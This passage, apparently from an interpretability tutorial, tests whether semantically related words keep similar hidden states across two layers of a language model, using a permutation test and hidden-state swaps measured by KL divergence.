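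The unrelated pairs, however, rise from 0.14 to 0.92. In layer 2, each anchor is closer to its related target than to any of the other four, so P is 20 out of 20, or 1. In layer 28, "horse" is closer to "cow" than to two of the other targets, and the counts for the other anchors are one, two, one and two, so P falls to 8 out of 20, or 0.4. By this measure, the related words have diverged and are no closer than unrelated ones in layer 28.

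Five targets can be assigned to five anchors in 120 ways, so we can check them all instead of sampling shuffles at random. In layer 2, only the real assignment has a P of 1, which gives a p-value of 1/120, or 0.008. In layer 28, 91 of the 120 assignments have a P of at least 0.4, which gives a p-value of 0.76.

To correct for testing two layers, we take the higher of each assignment's two values of P. With only two layers, we can skip dividing by the standard deviation. Two of the 120 assignments reach 1, the real one because of layer 2 and the one that pairs every anchor with its nearest target in layer 28, so the corrected p-value for layer 2 is 2/120, or 0.017. Related words are therefore closer than matched ones in layer 2, but we can't claim that they are closer in both layers, because the result for layer 28 alone is not significant.

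The rescaled similarity from earlier is a second measure. With the unrelated pairs as the baseline, it falls from 0.47 to about −0.1, which is consistent with P.

Suppose we exchange hidden states after layer 2. Replacing an anchor with its related target changes the later prediction by a KL divergence of 0.3 on average, while replacing it with an unrelated target changes it by 0.9. The related target causes the smaller change in 18 of the 20 comparisons. So in layer 2, the words that are close are also more interchangeable for the model. After layer 28, all the changes are around 0.01, because few layers remain to carry information from the exchanged word to "very". These small changes therefore don't show whether the model still treats "horse" and "cow" alike.

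In layer 28, the nearest target to "horse" is "coat", and the nearest to "river" is "cow". These pairs could be signs that words are regrouped by the next word the model predicts, but each anchor would have a nearest target among the five even without regrouping. To find out, we would look up the model's predictions after each word, choose new pairs with similar predictions but unrelated meanings, and run the same test on them. Using the pairs from this table would be circular, because we would have picked them for being close.
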